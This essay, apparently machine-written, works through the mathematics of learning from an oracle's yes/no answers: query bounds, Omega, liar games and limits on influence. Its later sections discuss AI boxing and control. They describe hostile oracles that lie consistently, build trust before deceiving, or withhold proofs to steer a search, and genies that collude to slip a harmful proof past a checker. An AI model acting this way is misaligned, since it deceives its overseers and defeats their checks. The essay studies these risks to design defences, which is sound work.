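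Better questions can also reduce the number of answers needed. *Fast Witness Extraction Using a Decision Oracle* (Björklund, Kaski and Kowalik, 2015) considers solutions that consist of k items out of n, such as ten useful parts in a catalogue of a thousand. The questioner can ask whether a given set of items contains a solution. Checking the catalogue item by item would take a thousand questions, but the paper shows that a number proportional to k log n is enough. One way is to use binary search to find the shortest stretch from the start of the catalogue that contains a solution. The last item in that stretch must belong to the solution, so the questioner keeps it and repeats the search for the next item. Ten rounds of ten questions make a hundred. There are about 2^78 ways to choose ten items from a thousand, so no method that can find every possible choice uses fewer than 78 questions.

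These searches rely on hearing each answer before asking the next question. *Finding a Hidden Edge* (2022) examines searches without this feedback, using a puzzle about networks that can be restated in terms of guests at a party. Among 100 guests, at least two know each other, and the questioner wants to find such a pair. He may name any group and ask whether it contains two people who know each other. If he hears each answer before asking the next question, he needs at most 14 questions by the method just described.

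If he has to write all the questions down beforehand, he needs at least 4,949. Imagine that everyone knows everyone, so every answer is yes, and his method names some pair. Now suppose that this pair are strangers after all. The method must name a different pair, so at least one answer must have changed to no. Make the new pair strangers too, and yet another answer must change. Answers that have changed to no stay that way, so each step uses up at least one question. There are 4,950 pairs, and this can go on until only one is left. So he can do hardly any better than asking about every pair separately. (A questioner who picks groups at random and accepts a small risk of failure can manage with fewer.)

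### What the questioner already has

Someone who types out a complete plan and asks "Would this work?" needs only one answer. Computer scientists describe this with conditional complexity, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. Shen compares it to sending a string to a friend who already knows a similar one. Here x is the plan and y is the question, and since the question contains the plan, K(x|y) is close to zero.

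The saving can't be larger than what y holds. Shen proves that, apart from a correction that grows only with the logarithms of the complexities,

K(x, y) = K(x|y) + K(y)

where K(x, y) is the complexity of the two strings together. It follows that K(x) is at most K(x|y) + K(y), give or take the same correction. If a plan has a complexity of 6,000 bits and a single answer completes it, the questioner must have brought nearly all of those 6,000 bits himself. This is why a dangerous plan that someone obtained from one yes is mostly the questioner's own work, while the same plan from a prefix search may contain ideas that nobody had thought of.

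But K ignores how long a program takes to run, which distorts the accounting for prefix search. Anyone who has the test V also has a short program for a plan, which tries every string in order and prints the first one that passes. So K(x|V) is tiny, as if the questioner already knew the plan. Yet for a plan of only 300 bits, running that program could take more than 10^64 years on a computer that tested a billion billion strings a second.

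Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, counts running time as well as program length. The Kt of a string x is the smallest value of |p| + log2 t for any program p that prints x in t steps, so doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the program. For a 300-bit plan, a program that tries every string scores about 300 because of its running time, and a program that contains the plan scores about 300 because of its length. Each answer in a prefix search halves the number of remaining strings, and so halves the computer time the questioner needs to try them all. Yes/no answers therefore convey the oracle's computation at the same rate as any other information.

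Charles Bennett defined a string's logical depth as the time its shortest program, or one only a few bits longer, takes to print it. Random strings are shallow, because the shortest program for one simply contains the string and prints it. A plan that came out of a long calculation may be deep. A questioner who asks for the shortest program for a deep plan may need few answers but then wait centuries for the program to finish, so he would do better to ask for a longer program that runs faster.

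### Settling many halting questions with a few answers

A questioner with a computer and unlimited time can learn much more from some answers than they seem to contain. Take three programs. The first checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The second checks the odd numbers and stops if it finds one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The third checks the numbers 2^(2^k) + 1 from k = 5 upwards and stops if it finds a prime. Knowing which of these programs ever stop would settle three old mathematical questions.

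Two yes/no answers are enough to find out which of three programs stop. The questioner first asks whether at least two of them stop. This is a single halting question, because he can write a program that runs all three side by side and stops as soon as two of them have. If the answer is yes, he asks whether all three stop, and if it is no, he asks whether at least one does. He now knows how many stop, so he runs all three until that many have stopped, and then he knows that the rest never will.

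Three programs can stop or not stop in eight possible combinations, but two yes/no answers allow only four transcripts. The questioner works out the rest on his own computer. He learns from the answers how many of the programs stop, then runs all three until that many have stopped, at which point he knows that any still running will never stop.

The method extends to any number of programs. The count for 2^n − 1 programs lies between 0 and 2^n − 1, so binary search finds it with n answers, and ten answers are enough for a thousand programs. Gasarch writes in *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries* that Richard Beigel, Louise Hay and James Owings discovered this independently in the early 1980s. *Terse, Superterse, and Verbose Sets* (Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues, 1993) calls a set "verbose" if its questions allow this saving.

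No oracle of any kind can always determine which of 2^n programs halt using only n yes/no answers. Gasarch, in *Bounded Queries in Computability Theory*, proves the smallest case, two programs and one answer. If a procedure could do this, we could run it twice on programs x and y, once assuming the oracle said yes and once assuming it said no. One run would have to give the true result for both programs, though the other might be wrong or never finish.

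A computer could try to decide whether x stops without an oracle by searching for a partner y for which both runs finish and agree about x. If every x had a partner, this search would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so some program x0 has none. Whether x0 stops is a single fact that can be written into a program. For any y, that program can run the procedure both ways on x0 and y until one run gives the right result for x0. That run must also be right about y. Otherwise the other run would be the correct one, and both runs would agree about x0, making y a partner. The program would therefore solve the halting problem, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

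Here too, it matters whether the questioner can see one answer before choosing the next question. Gasarch shows that even 999 halting questions can't determine which of a thousand programs halt if they must all be written in advance. If the oracle accepts other kinds of question, ten written in advance are enough, each asking for one binary digit of the number of programs that halt.

The wait has no time limit, and a single wrong answer can make it endless. If three of seven programs stop but the answers imply that four do, the questioner will wait forever for the fourth. No AI could give such answers reliably anyway, since an AI is a program and no program can decide every halting question.

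The saving in answers seems to disappear when the computation must be quick. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, though nobody had proved it when Amir and Gasarch (1988) wrote *Polynomial terse sets*. They showed that P differs from NP if and only if, for each of the hardest problems in NP, settling k questions quickly takes k answers. Beigel showed in *NP-hard Sets are P-Superterse Unless R = NP* that even a different oracle wouldn't reduce this number, unless quick programs that make random choices can solve everything in NP. So quickly finding out whether each of a thousand formulas is satisfiable probably takes a thousand answers.

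### Chaitin's Ω

Chaitin found a number whose digits settle halting questions with no waste at all. Take a computer that reads its program one bit at a time and knows from the bits themselves when the program ends, so that no program is the beginning of another. Feed it coin tosses. Ω is the probability that it eventually stops:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), added up over every program p that stops.

Suppose a toy computer has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, of which 0 and 110 stop. Its halting probability Ω is 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary. A questioner who knows these three digits runs all four programs. Once 0 and 110 have stopped, he has accounted for 5/8, which is all of Ω. If 10 or 111 also stopped, the total would be at least 3/4, or 0.110, which contradicts the digits he was given, so he knows that neither will ever stop.

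The same argument works for real computers, which have endlessly many programs. *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, also by Chaitin, describes the calculation in stages. Stage K consists of running every program of up to K bits for K seconds and adding up the contributions of those that have stopped. Once the total matches the first N digits of Ω, every program of up to N bits that will ever stop has already stopped.

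*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that there are 2^(N+1) − 1 strings of up to N bits, so asking about each one separately would take that many answers. Learning the first N bits of Ω takes N answers, only about one answer fewer than learning how many of the programs stop. But the same bits of Ω remain useful for longer programs, whereas the questioner would need a new count each time he raised the length limit.

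Nobody can compress the digits of Ω, either. Suppose a program much shorter than N bits printed the first N of them. With a short addition, it could find every program of up to N bits that stops, collect what they print, and print a string that isn't in the collection. No program of up to N bits can print that string, but the extended program is itself shorter than N bits, which is a contradiction. In *The Halting Probability Omega*, Chaitin extends the result to any N digits of Ω, not only the first ones. An oracle therefore can't convey N digits of Ω in many fewer than N answers.

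Computing Ω from the answers to halting questions is harder than the reverse. The complete digits of Ω and a complete list of which programs stop can each be computed from the other, so Tadaki (2009), in *Chaitin Ω numbers and halting problems*, compares the two at finite sizes. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, by Calude, Dinneen and Shu, determines which programs of up to 84 bits stop on one particular computer, but this gives only the first 64 digits of Ω for certain. Each longer program that stops adds very little to Ω, but there are so many of them that together they can change earlier digits.

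A few thousand digits of Ω would be enough to settle all three number searches above, since each needs only a short program. But the questioner would still have to run the calculation until it matched the digits he had been given. Chaitin notes that the number of stages this takes grows faster than any computable function of N, so no single program could calculate, for every N, the longest he might have to wait.

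## Answers that may be false: error correction and checkable proofs

One false answer can ruin everything a questioner works out from a series of answers. In a prefix search, if the third answer is wrong, all the later questions will be about plans with the wrong beginning. A wrong digit of Ω can convince him that a program will never stop when it will. He can protect himself by asking extra questions to find the false answers, but this works only if there is a limit on how many are false. He can also refuse to believe an answer unless it comes with a proof.

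### Honest mistakes

Suppose an oracle means well but gives the wrong answer with probability p, independently each time. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel, which MIT's *18.310 lecture notes* define as one that passes each bit intact with probability 1 − p and flips it with probability p. It is symmetric because a 0 and a 1 are equally likely to flip. The capacity of a channel is the most information, in bits per answer, that it can carry reliably. Shannon's theory gives this one a capacity of

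C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

H(p) is the entropy of whether a given answer is wrong. A questioner who has worked out the truth also knows which answers were wrong, and he learned both from the same answers. Learning which were wrong uses up H(p) bits of each answer, leaving 1 − H(p) bits for what he wanted to know. The table applies this to the 6,000-bit plan.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Bits per answer | Questions for the plan |
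|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.92 | about 6,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 | about 11,300 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.19 | about 31,800 |
| 1 in 2 | 0 | no number is enough |

An oracle that is wrong half the time is no more useful than a coin toss, but one that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the questioner can reverse every answer.

The obvious way to reduce errors is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. If one answer in ten is wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong 2.8% of the time, which would leave about 170 wrong bits in the plan. To get the chance of any error in the plan below 1%, the questioner would have to ask each question 21 times, for a total of 126,000 questions.

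He can get much closer to 11,300 if each question covers many bits at once, such as "Among bits 3, 17 and 40, is the number of 1s odd?" The mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied an even simpler approach, in which each question asks about a random group of candidates. According to Pelc's survey *Searching games with errors* (2002), Rényi showed that about log2 M / (1 − H(p)) such questions will pick out one of M candidates with any chosen probability of success below 1. The true candidate fits about nine answers in ten, while a wrong one fits only about half by chance, so the true one stands out after enough answers.

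In *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański give a method for finding an unknown number by asking only "Is it less than c?" when some answers may be false. The questioner first gives every number the same weight. After each answer, he raises the weights of the numbers that fit it relative to those that don't, then chooses the next c to split the total weight as evenly as possible. If the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to a million and one answer in ten is wrong, he can be 99% sure of finding it after an average of at most 56 questions, compared with 20 if all the answers were true.

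These figures assume that errors are independent, which is generous for an AI, because a system that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Pelc describes a version of the problem in which the questioner cannot repeat a question or ask its exact opposite. With M candidates, 2^(M−2) different questions separate any given pair, and if half of those answers are false, the questioner cannot tell the two candidates apart. The questioner can therefore succeed only if fewer than 2^(M−3) answers are false. With four candidates, the questioner can tolerate one false answer but not two.

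Varying the questions doesn't help if the oracle's mistakes are consistent with each other. Suppose the oracle believes that drug 5 is the best of the laboratory's sixteen, when the best is drug 12. All its answers will fit drug 5, so the questioner will find no contradiction.

### Ulam's question

In 1976 Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes/no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once or twice. Rényi had described a similar game in 1961, so researchers now call these Rényi–Ulam games. Pelc found it hard to think of a practical example with deliberate lies, apart from enemy interference in wartime. Most of the uses he lists involve faulty equipment or misleading medical tests. A scheming oracle would be another example of deliberate lying.

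With true answers, 20 questions are enough. With one possible lie, the answer is 25, and Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a short proof. The lower limit comes from counting transcripts again. If the questioner asks q questions, the oracle can lie on any one of them or on none, so each number can produce q + 1 different transcripts. No transcript may belong to two numbers, or the questioner couldn't tell them apart. There are only 2^q transcripts, so

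n(q + 1) ≤ 2^q.

With 24 questions this allows at most 671,088 numbers, which is too few. With 25 it allows 1,290,555.

The inequality shows only that 24 questions aren't enough. To show that 25 are, Osthus and Watkinson have the questioner use the first 20 to ask for the number's binary digits. This leaves 21 candidates. One, the clean candidate, fits every answer, and each of the others fits all but one. If one of the others is the number, the oracle has already used its lie and every later answer must be true. The remaining five questions go as follows.

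| Questions left | Candidates left | Ask whether it is the clean candidate or one of | Candidates left after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the clean one and 20 others | 11 of the others | 10 |
| 4 | the clean one and 11 others | 4 of the others | 8 |
| 3 | the clean one and 4 others | 1 of the others | 4 |
| 2 | the clean one and 1 other | none of the others | 2 |

After a no, the clean candidate also has an answer against it. Whichever remaining candidate is correct, the oracle has already lied, so the questioner can trust later answers and halve the list with each question. After a yes, the candidates outside the group have two answers against them and drop out, and the questioner moves on to the next row.

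The number of extra questions needed to allow for at most one lie grows very slowly with the length of the search. Finding one of 2^6000 possible plans takes 6,013 questions instead of 6,000. The questioner also has to learn which answer was a lie, or that none was, and thirteen extra questions are needed because 2^13 is the first power of two big enough to cover those 6,014 possibilities. *The entropy of lies* (2018) uses the same reasoning for candidates that aren't equally likely: whoever identifies the right one also learns the positions of the lies, which takes extra questions. Likely candidates take fewer questions to reach, so there are fewer places where a lie could occur and fewer extra questions are needed.

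The questioner needs mixed groups like those in the table to do this well. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing "Twenty Questions" with a Liar*, studied the case where he may ask only about single binary digits. With a million numbers and one possible lie, he then needs 41 questions, two about each of the twenty digits and one more in case a pair of answers disagrees.

Each number can produce one transcript for each way of placing e or fewer lies among the q answers. Pelc reports that finding one number among a million takes 29 questions with up to two lies, 33 with up to three and 36 with up to four. When nine or more lies are allowed, it takes exactly 3e + 26 questions, so each additional lie adds three questions.

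### How large a share of lies a questioner can survive

A fixed number of lies is an odd assumption for a long conversation, since an oracle that lies now and then will tell more lies in a thousand answers than in ten. Spencer and Winkler (*Three Thresholds for a Liar*, 1992) instead let up to a fixed share of the answers be false, and found that the largest share the questioner can tolerate depends on the rules of play.

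| Rules | The questioner can win if the share of lies is below |
|---|---|
| The oracle sees all the questions before it answers any | 1/4 |
| The questioner hears each answer before asking the next question, and the limit applies to the whole game | 1/3 |
| As above, but the limit applies at every point in the game | 1/2 |

Below these shares, he needs a number of questions proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates. Above them, he can't be sure of winning no matter how many questions he asks, unless there are very few candidates.

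The figure of 1/4 follows from counting pairs of candidates. Any question divides the candidates into a yes group and a no group, and with many candidates it separates at most about half of all the pairs. So there must be a pair that only about half of the questions separate. An oracle that has seen the whole list of questions can find that pair and answer half of the separating questions in favour of one candidate and half in favour of the other. About a quarter of the answers are then lies whichever candidate is right, and the questioner can't tell which one it is.

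If the questioner can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers, he can limit the damage each lie does. Dhagat and colleagues describe a method using prefix questions. Suppose the oracle has said that the string begins with 01. The questioner asks whether it begins with 010 and, if the answer is no, whether it begins with 011. If that answer is also no, the three answers contradict each other, so at least one is a lie. He discards all three, goes back a step and carries on. Each lie therefore wastes at most three answers, and if fewer than a third of the answers are lies, they can't waste all his questions. He needs at most about (2 log2 n + 1)/(1 − 3r) questions for n candidates and a share r of lies. With one lie in ten, the bound for the 6,000-bit plan is 17,145 questions.

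Asking for the plan's bits one at a time works much worse. If a tenth of the answers may be lies, the oracle can use all of its lies on questions about a single bit. To be certain of a bit, the questioner must therefore spend more than a tenth of his questions on it, so he can't be certain of more than nine bits, however many questions he asks. That is enough for only the first character of a plan that a truthful oracle could spell out in full.

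If the oracle may lie in a third or more of its answers overall, and there are at least five candidates to begin with, it can always leave at least two possible, because it can save its lies for when they do the most damage. It can't save them this way if the limit applies after every answer. An oracle that may never have lied in more than 40% of its answers so far must answer the first two questions truthfully, and a questioner who suspects a lie can repeat a question until a false answer would break the limit. If the limit is half and there are at least three candidates, the questioner again can't be sure of narrowing them to one.

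Pelc cites a result by Ryan Borgstrom and Rao Kosaraju for the case where the only limit on false answers is on their overall share, and that limit is between a third and a half. The questioner can still use comparison questions to narrow the candidates to a short list, whose length doesn't grow with the number he started with. If he can test the items himself, that may be all he needs.

### Lies without limit

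All of these methods require the questioner to know the limit in advance, because he has to choose p, e or r before he can decide how many questions to ask and when to stop. If the oracle may lie without limit, Pelc writes, its answers "do not provide the Questioner with any information."

Such an oracle needn't contradict itself. To get the laboratory to develop drug 5, it can give exactly the answers that an honest oracle would give if drug 5 were best. The questioner can ask a million questions, and repeat, rephrase and combine them, without finding a contradiction. Error correction finds lies by looking for disagreements among the answers, so it can't detect these.

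A record of true answers doesn't supply the missing limit. The oracle in aiiixiii's sketch answered correctly for a long time so that people would believe it later, and a thousand true answers are consistent with a plan to lie on the next one. Unless the oracle has a reason to be honest over many questions, its record shows only how it behaved when nothing important was at stake.

Pelc discusses games with "half-lies", where every yes is true but a no may be false. In optical communication, for example, a detector can miss a photon that someone sent, but in the idealised model it never registers one that nobody sent. If at most one no is false, finding one of 2^m items takes one or two fewer questions than if the false answer could be either a yes or a no. The idea of a yes that can't be false is useful even when there is no limit on the number of false noes.

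### Answers that come with a proof

Someone who claims that a number is composite can prove it by naming its factors, which anyone can multiply to check. A formal proof makes many more claims checkable in the same way. It is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A simple program can check the list line by line, regardless of where the proof came from.

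Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, develops the idea of such an oracle through a dialogue. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob looks for ways it could go wrong. She proposes sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. He worries that it could manipulate the people who hear its answers, so she limits the answers to a few bits and fixes when they arrive. She would then ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger. Bob replies that they would have no reason to trust the answer, which could steer them towards building a hostile AI later.

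In Alice's last version, the AI no longer answers freely. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a system of axioms that can serve as a foundation for most of mathematics. A checker reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker so that nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work.

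People can trust a 1 from this system even if the AI is hostile, because the AI can produce a 1 only by supplying a valid proof. They learn much less from a 0. Suppose they ask about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers, and get a 0. There may be no proof from these axioms, there may be one that the AI couldn't find in the time allowed, or the AI may have found one and withheld it.

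People could also ask for a proof of the opposite statement. If they get a 1, they know the hypothesis is false, provided the axioms are consistent. If both requests fail, they still don't know whether it is true. The AI can withhold a proof, but it can't make them believe something false.

Trust in a proof also depends on the program that checks it. A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano's post about the genie in a bottle, objected that plenty of supposedly secure software had turned out to have flaws. Another estimated that good software has one error per million lines, then revised this to one per 10,000 after seeing some evidence. At the revised rate, a thousand-line checker would have about a 10% chance of containing an error. That is a serious risk if a superintelligence is looking for the error, though people can examine such a short program far more closely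 than most.

A third commenter claimed that a secure checker is impossible because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Others pointed out that the theorem limits what a program can prove or disprove, whereas a checker only has to verify the proof it is given.

Most mathematical software today doesn't provide this kind of assurance. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, compare computer algebra systems, which give the answer to an equation or an integral, with theorem provers, which accept only what follows step by step from their axioms. They regard computer algebra systems as primitive oracles for mathematics and want researchers to connect them to theorem provers, so that the provers could check their results. The obstacle is that writing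 out a proof in enough detail for a prover is often harder than doing the mathematics in the ordinary way.

### Christiano's genie

Christiano tried to make the 0 trustworthy too. The genie in his post hates humanity, but its stronger wish is for its owner to release it into another world, from which it can't affect people, instead of destroying it. The owner can make as many new genies as he likes, so he uses a new one for each question in the prefix search. The filter tells him only whether it received a valid proof with the requested bits. He releases the genie if it did and destroys the genie if it didn't.

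The genie can't fake a yes, because the filter checks the proof. If it can't find a proof, nothing it does will change the report. It can lie only by withholding a proof it has found, and then it dies. So a genie with these preferences hands over a proof whenever it can, and a no means it couldn't find one.

The owner can't tell the genies that failed honestly from the liars, so he has to destroy both. One commenter noted that the genie asked for a one-bit proof of the Riemann hypothesis is bound to be destroyed.

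For a real AI, Christiano replaces release and destruction with a reward button and a punishment button. The AI must want the first pressed before the second, and care about nothing that happens afterwards. Otherwise it might accept punishment now in the hope that a future AI it helped escape would press its reward button many times. He thought an AI with such a simple goal would be much easier to build than one that shares human values. The scheme also needs a flawless checker, owners who keep their promises, and a box with no other way out.

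The commenters mostly attacked the genies' wishes. Several argued that the genies could cooperate without communicating, since each could work out what the others would do in the same position. One suggested that this way they could all decide to work towards the first proof, in numerical order, that contains some message harmful to humanity, and withhold any proof that would lead the search elsewhere.

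The night-shift rotas show that one lie can be enough to do this. The first question in the search is whether there is a valid rota without Ann. If every answer is true, the first is yes and the search ends with Ben and Cara. If the first answer is a false no and the rest are true, the search ends with Ann and Dev. That rota also obeys every rule, so checking it won't reveal the lie. In Christiano's version, the owner would have destroyed one genie, and the others would have got the proof they wanted past the filter.

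Christiano replied that no genie would agree to be the one that dies, because the others couldn't repay it and by assumption it values its own release above anything they could do afterwards. Another commenter accepted the logic but doubted the assumption, because a genie that expected its allies to take over our universe might also expect them to undo its punishment in some way people hadn't foreseen.

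A different critic asked why the scheme needed so many genies. If the threat of destruction makes a genie honest, the owner could just ask for the shortest proof in plain English. Christiano answered that a threat works only if the owner can tell when to carry it out. The owner can't recognise a lie in plain English, but in Christiano's scheme the only possible lie produces a no, and the owner punishes every no. This is a good answer and explains why Christiano put so much work into the filter, but it doesn't show that the threat would be strong enough.

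He came to think this was the weak point. To prove the scheme safe, someone would need a theorem about what a rational agent does, and nobody knew how to prove even simple theorems of that kind. His example was an AI that wants its reward button pressed but suspects it is only a simulation. It might refuse to press the button because it fears the real button will be pressed only if the simulated AI refrains.

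Even so, only a no can be false. Every yes still guarantees that a proof exists, and any proof the search finds is valid, but the genies may have chosen which valid proof it finds. One commenter suggested asking only questions with a single correct answer, so that the genies could block the search but not steer it towards a different proof.

### What provability answers are good for

Bob also complains that Alice's final design is useless. He worries that other people may build dangerous AI, and that whoever has a safe one must somehow use it to prevent a catastrophe. Alice suggests that her oracle could advance mathematics by two centuries, but Bob doesn't see how that would save the world. He works on the mathematics of AI safety, and he says his group hardly ever knows exactly which theorem it wants to prove. Most of the work is in thinking up the theorems. He estimates that the oracle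 would have advanced his field by a week or a month, and some other fields by decades.

Alice then proposes that the oracle suggest theorems itself, such as the outline of a safe design for an AI. Bob objects that this would give the oracle back the freedom that the proofs took away. It could choose a framework that contained a hidden trick and then prove something true about it.

His argument shows only that nobody in the conversation could name a use. An oracle that settled any provable statement might have uses that people would discover only once they had it. But Bob's point about coordination is hard to avoid. A safe, limited oracle doesn't stop anyone else from building a different kind of AI.

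People could also use the oracle to design computer programs or chips. They would write an exact specification, ask whether any design meets it, and then find one by prefix search. A commenter on the Arbital entry made the related point that the provability oracle is equivalent to a good program for solving satisfiability problems. The weakness is again that the oracle could falsely answer no. People can easily check a design once they have it, but there may be no short proof that no design meets the specification.

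Interactive proofs, in which the checker asks questions back, could remove this weakness. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green has two balls, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend has to say whether the man swapped them. If the balls were the same colour and otherwise identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct replies would therefore convince the man that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself. The test works because the friend never sees the coin.

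Computer scientists have proved that a checker with an ordinary computer and private coin tosses can verify the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE in this way. PSPACE contains every yes/no problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. The checker could therefore verify the claim that no design beginning with certain bits meets the specification. At each step of a prefix search, the oracle could then give only a verified yes, a verified no, or no answer, so it could not use a false no to lead the search to a different design.

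This would help with problems that people can state exactly. They could find proofs, write software to a specification, discover security holes and perhaps break ciphers. These results would be valuable, and many would bring the oracle's owner money and power, but they wouldn't by themselves stop others from building dangerous AI. News of the oracle's success might even draw more investment into the field. A better candidate for stopping others is a design for machines that build things atom by atom, since physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws. Nobody knows whether anyone could write the specification, and a flaw in it would produce a flaw in the machine.

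Nobody knows how much extra computing the oracle would need to answer the checker's questions, and it can still refuse to answer them. If it refuses one line of questions and answers another, people will tend to follow the one that gets results, so the oracle may steer them towards a plan it has chosen. They could switch to a different AI when they suspect this, but they would have to guess which problems were too hard for the first one. They could also decide in advance what to ask after each possible reply, including silence. The oracle's silences could then no longer lead them to ask unplanned questions, but they would need to know from the start which questions would lead where they want to go.

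## Bounds on influence: how far a few answers can change an outcome

An oracle has a limited number of transcripts to choose from, even if it lies freely or chooses which of many true plans to reveal. This limits its influence, meaning how far its choice of answers can change the probability of an outcome. The limit holds regardless of the oracle's goals or intelligence.

### Replacing the oracle with a coin

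Suppose someone secretly replaces the oracle with a coin. People trust the answers as much as before, choose their questions by the same rules and act on the replies in the same way, but each yes or no now comes from a toss. Let q be the probability that some outcome, such as the escape of a virus from a laboratory, happens under these conditions. With the real oracle giving n yes/no answers, the probability of that outcome is at most

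2^n · q.

This limit holds because n coin tosses match all n of the oracle's answers with probability 1/2^n, whatever those answers are. When they match, people using the coin hear the same answers, ask the same questions and do the same things as they would with the oracle, so the coin leads to the outcome whenever the oracle does. The coin therefore leads to the outcome at least 1/2^n times as often as the oracle, which is equivalent to the limit.

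For example, suppose a technician opens a freezer only if he hears no, yes, yes, and the freezer holds the virus one time in ten. If coin flips determine the answers, the virus gets out with probability 1/8 × 1/10 = 1/80. An oracle whose goal is to release the virus gives those three answers every time, which raises the probability eightfold, to 1/10. It can't raise the probability further because it doesn't control what is in the freezer.

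| Probability with coin tosses (q) | Answers | Highest probability with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 20 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 30 | about 1 in a thousand |
| 1 in a billion | 20 | about 1 in a thousand |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 1 (no protection) |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 (no protection) |

The last row describes someone who asks "Should I press the button?" and obeys the answer. If a coin flip chose the answer, he would press it half the time, so one answer from the oracle is enough to decide whether he does. If the oracle may also say "undetermined", each answer can triple the probability of an outcome instead of doubling it. Twenty answers can then raise a probability of one in a trillion to about one in 290.

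*Measuring Optimization Power*, a post on GreaterWrong, measures this kind of steering in bits, with one bit for each halving of the probability that a random choice would produce a result at least as good. An outcome that would happen once in a trillion random tries takes about 40 bits of steering. Twenty yes/no answers supply at most 20 of those bits, so the rest must come from luck.

The same limit applies to good outcomes. If coin tosses would lead a laboratory to a cure once in a trillion tries, the laboratory needs about 40 answers to be sure of getting it. But the limit also allows 40 answers to guarantee a disaster that is just as likely under coin tosses. Rationing the answers therefore helps only if the disaster is much less likely than the cure when the answers are random.

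### The same bound in statistics

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a closely related theorem for a problem in statistics. Analysts often set aside part of their data, the holdout set, to check whether a pattern they found in the rest is real. If they check many patterns against the same holdout set and let each result guide the next attempt, they eventually find a pattern that fits it by accident. The theorem limits this risk using the number of possible transcripts, |Y|. If each fixed transcript leads to a bad result with probability at most β, the overall probability of a bad result is at most |Y| · β.

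To apply this to an oracle, let the data be the state of the world and the results of the checks be the oracle's answers. With n yes/no answers, |Y| is 2^n. The proof adds up the probabilities of a bad result over all the transcripts, which gives 2^n times their average. Coin-flip answers would make every transcript equally likely, so the average is q and the limit is 2^n · q. This version is slightly stronger than the published theorem, which uses the largest probability, because the average can be much smaller.

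Suppose a company tests a program on 10,000 held-back examples. By a standard inequality, the probability that the test overstates the program's accuracy by three percentage points or more is at most about 1.5 in 100 million. If the programmers have already heard 20 yes/no results from the same examples and adjusted the program each time, this bound rises to about 1.6%. After 26 results, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

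Dwork and colleagues also noticed that many checks may produce only a short description. If nearly every reply is "no problem", the transcript can be described by listing the few exceptions. The same idea applies to an oracle that watches for danger. Suppose people ask it 1,000 questions of the form "Should we stop?" and end the session after its second yes. Only 500,501 transcripts are possible, fewer than 2^19. These 1,000 answers therefore can't raise the probability as much as 19 unrestricted answers could, though q now refers to picking one of the 500,501 transcripts at random.

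### Why an average of one bit is not enough

Limiting the number of answers is safer than limiting the average amount of information. An oracle that knows a 40-bit password might send it one time in eighty and send 40 random bits otherwise. The mutual information between its message and the password is less than half a bit, because the message is usually random. Yet someone who types in whatever it sends gets into the account once in eighty tries, instead of once in a trillion by guessing.

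Dwork and colleagues therefore introduced max-information, which deals with the worst case. The max-information between the world X and the answers Y is the smallest k for which

P(X = x | Y = y) ≤ 2^k · P(X = x)

for every state x and every transcript y. In words, hearing the answers never makes any state of the world more than 2^k times as likely as before. They proved that any event is then at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if people heard answers meant for a different, unrelated world.

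A single yes/no answer can have far more than one bit of max-information. If the oracle says yes in only one state of the world, and that state has probability one in a thousand, a yes makes it a thousand times as likely, which is about ten bits. Dwork and colleagues address this by letting the bound fail with a small probability β, which limits the max-information of n yes/no answers to at most n + log2(1/β).

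Max-information is a more general tool than counting transcripts, but it gives a weaker bound for short answers. If no transcript leads to a disaster more often than once in a trillion, counting transcripts limits the chance of disaster from an oracle with 20 yes/no answers to about one in a million, while max-information limits it only to about one in 500. But max-information adds up from one step to the next, and it also covers long answers that reveal little because they contain noise. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that low mutual information keeps a very unlikely accident fairly unlikely but doesn't give the strong guarantees that max-information does. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows how to turn a limit on mutual information into one on max-information.

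Adding noise to an oracle's answers reduces its influence. Suppose a device outside the oracle's control reverses each answer with probability 1/4. The oracle can then make a particular answer come out with probability at most 3/4, compared with 1/2 for a coin flip, so each answer multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most 1.5 instead of 2. Twenty noisy answers can multiply it by at most about 3,300, compared with about a million for twenty noiseless answers.

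But the questioner does better to ask fewer questions than to add noise to the answers. Twenty answers with that much noise carry at most 3.8 bits of information, and he could get as much from four clear answers, which multiply the probability by at most 16.

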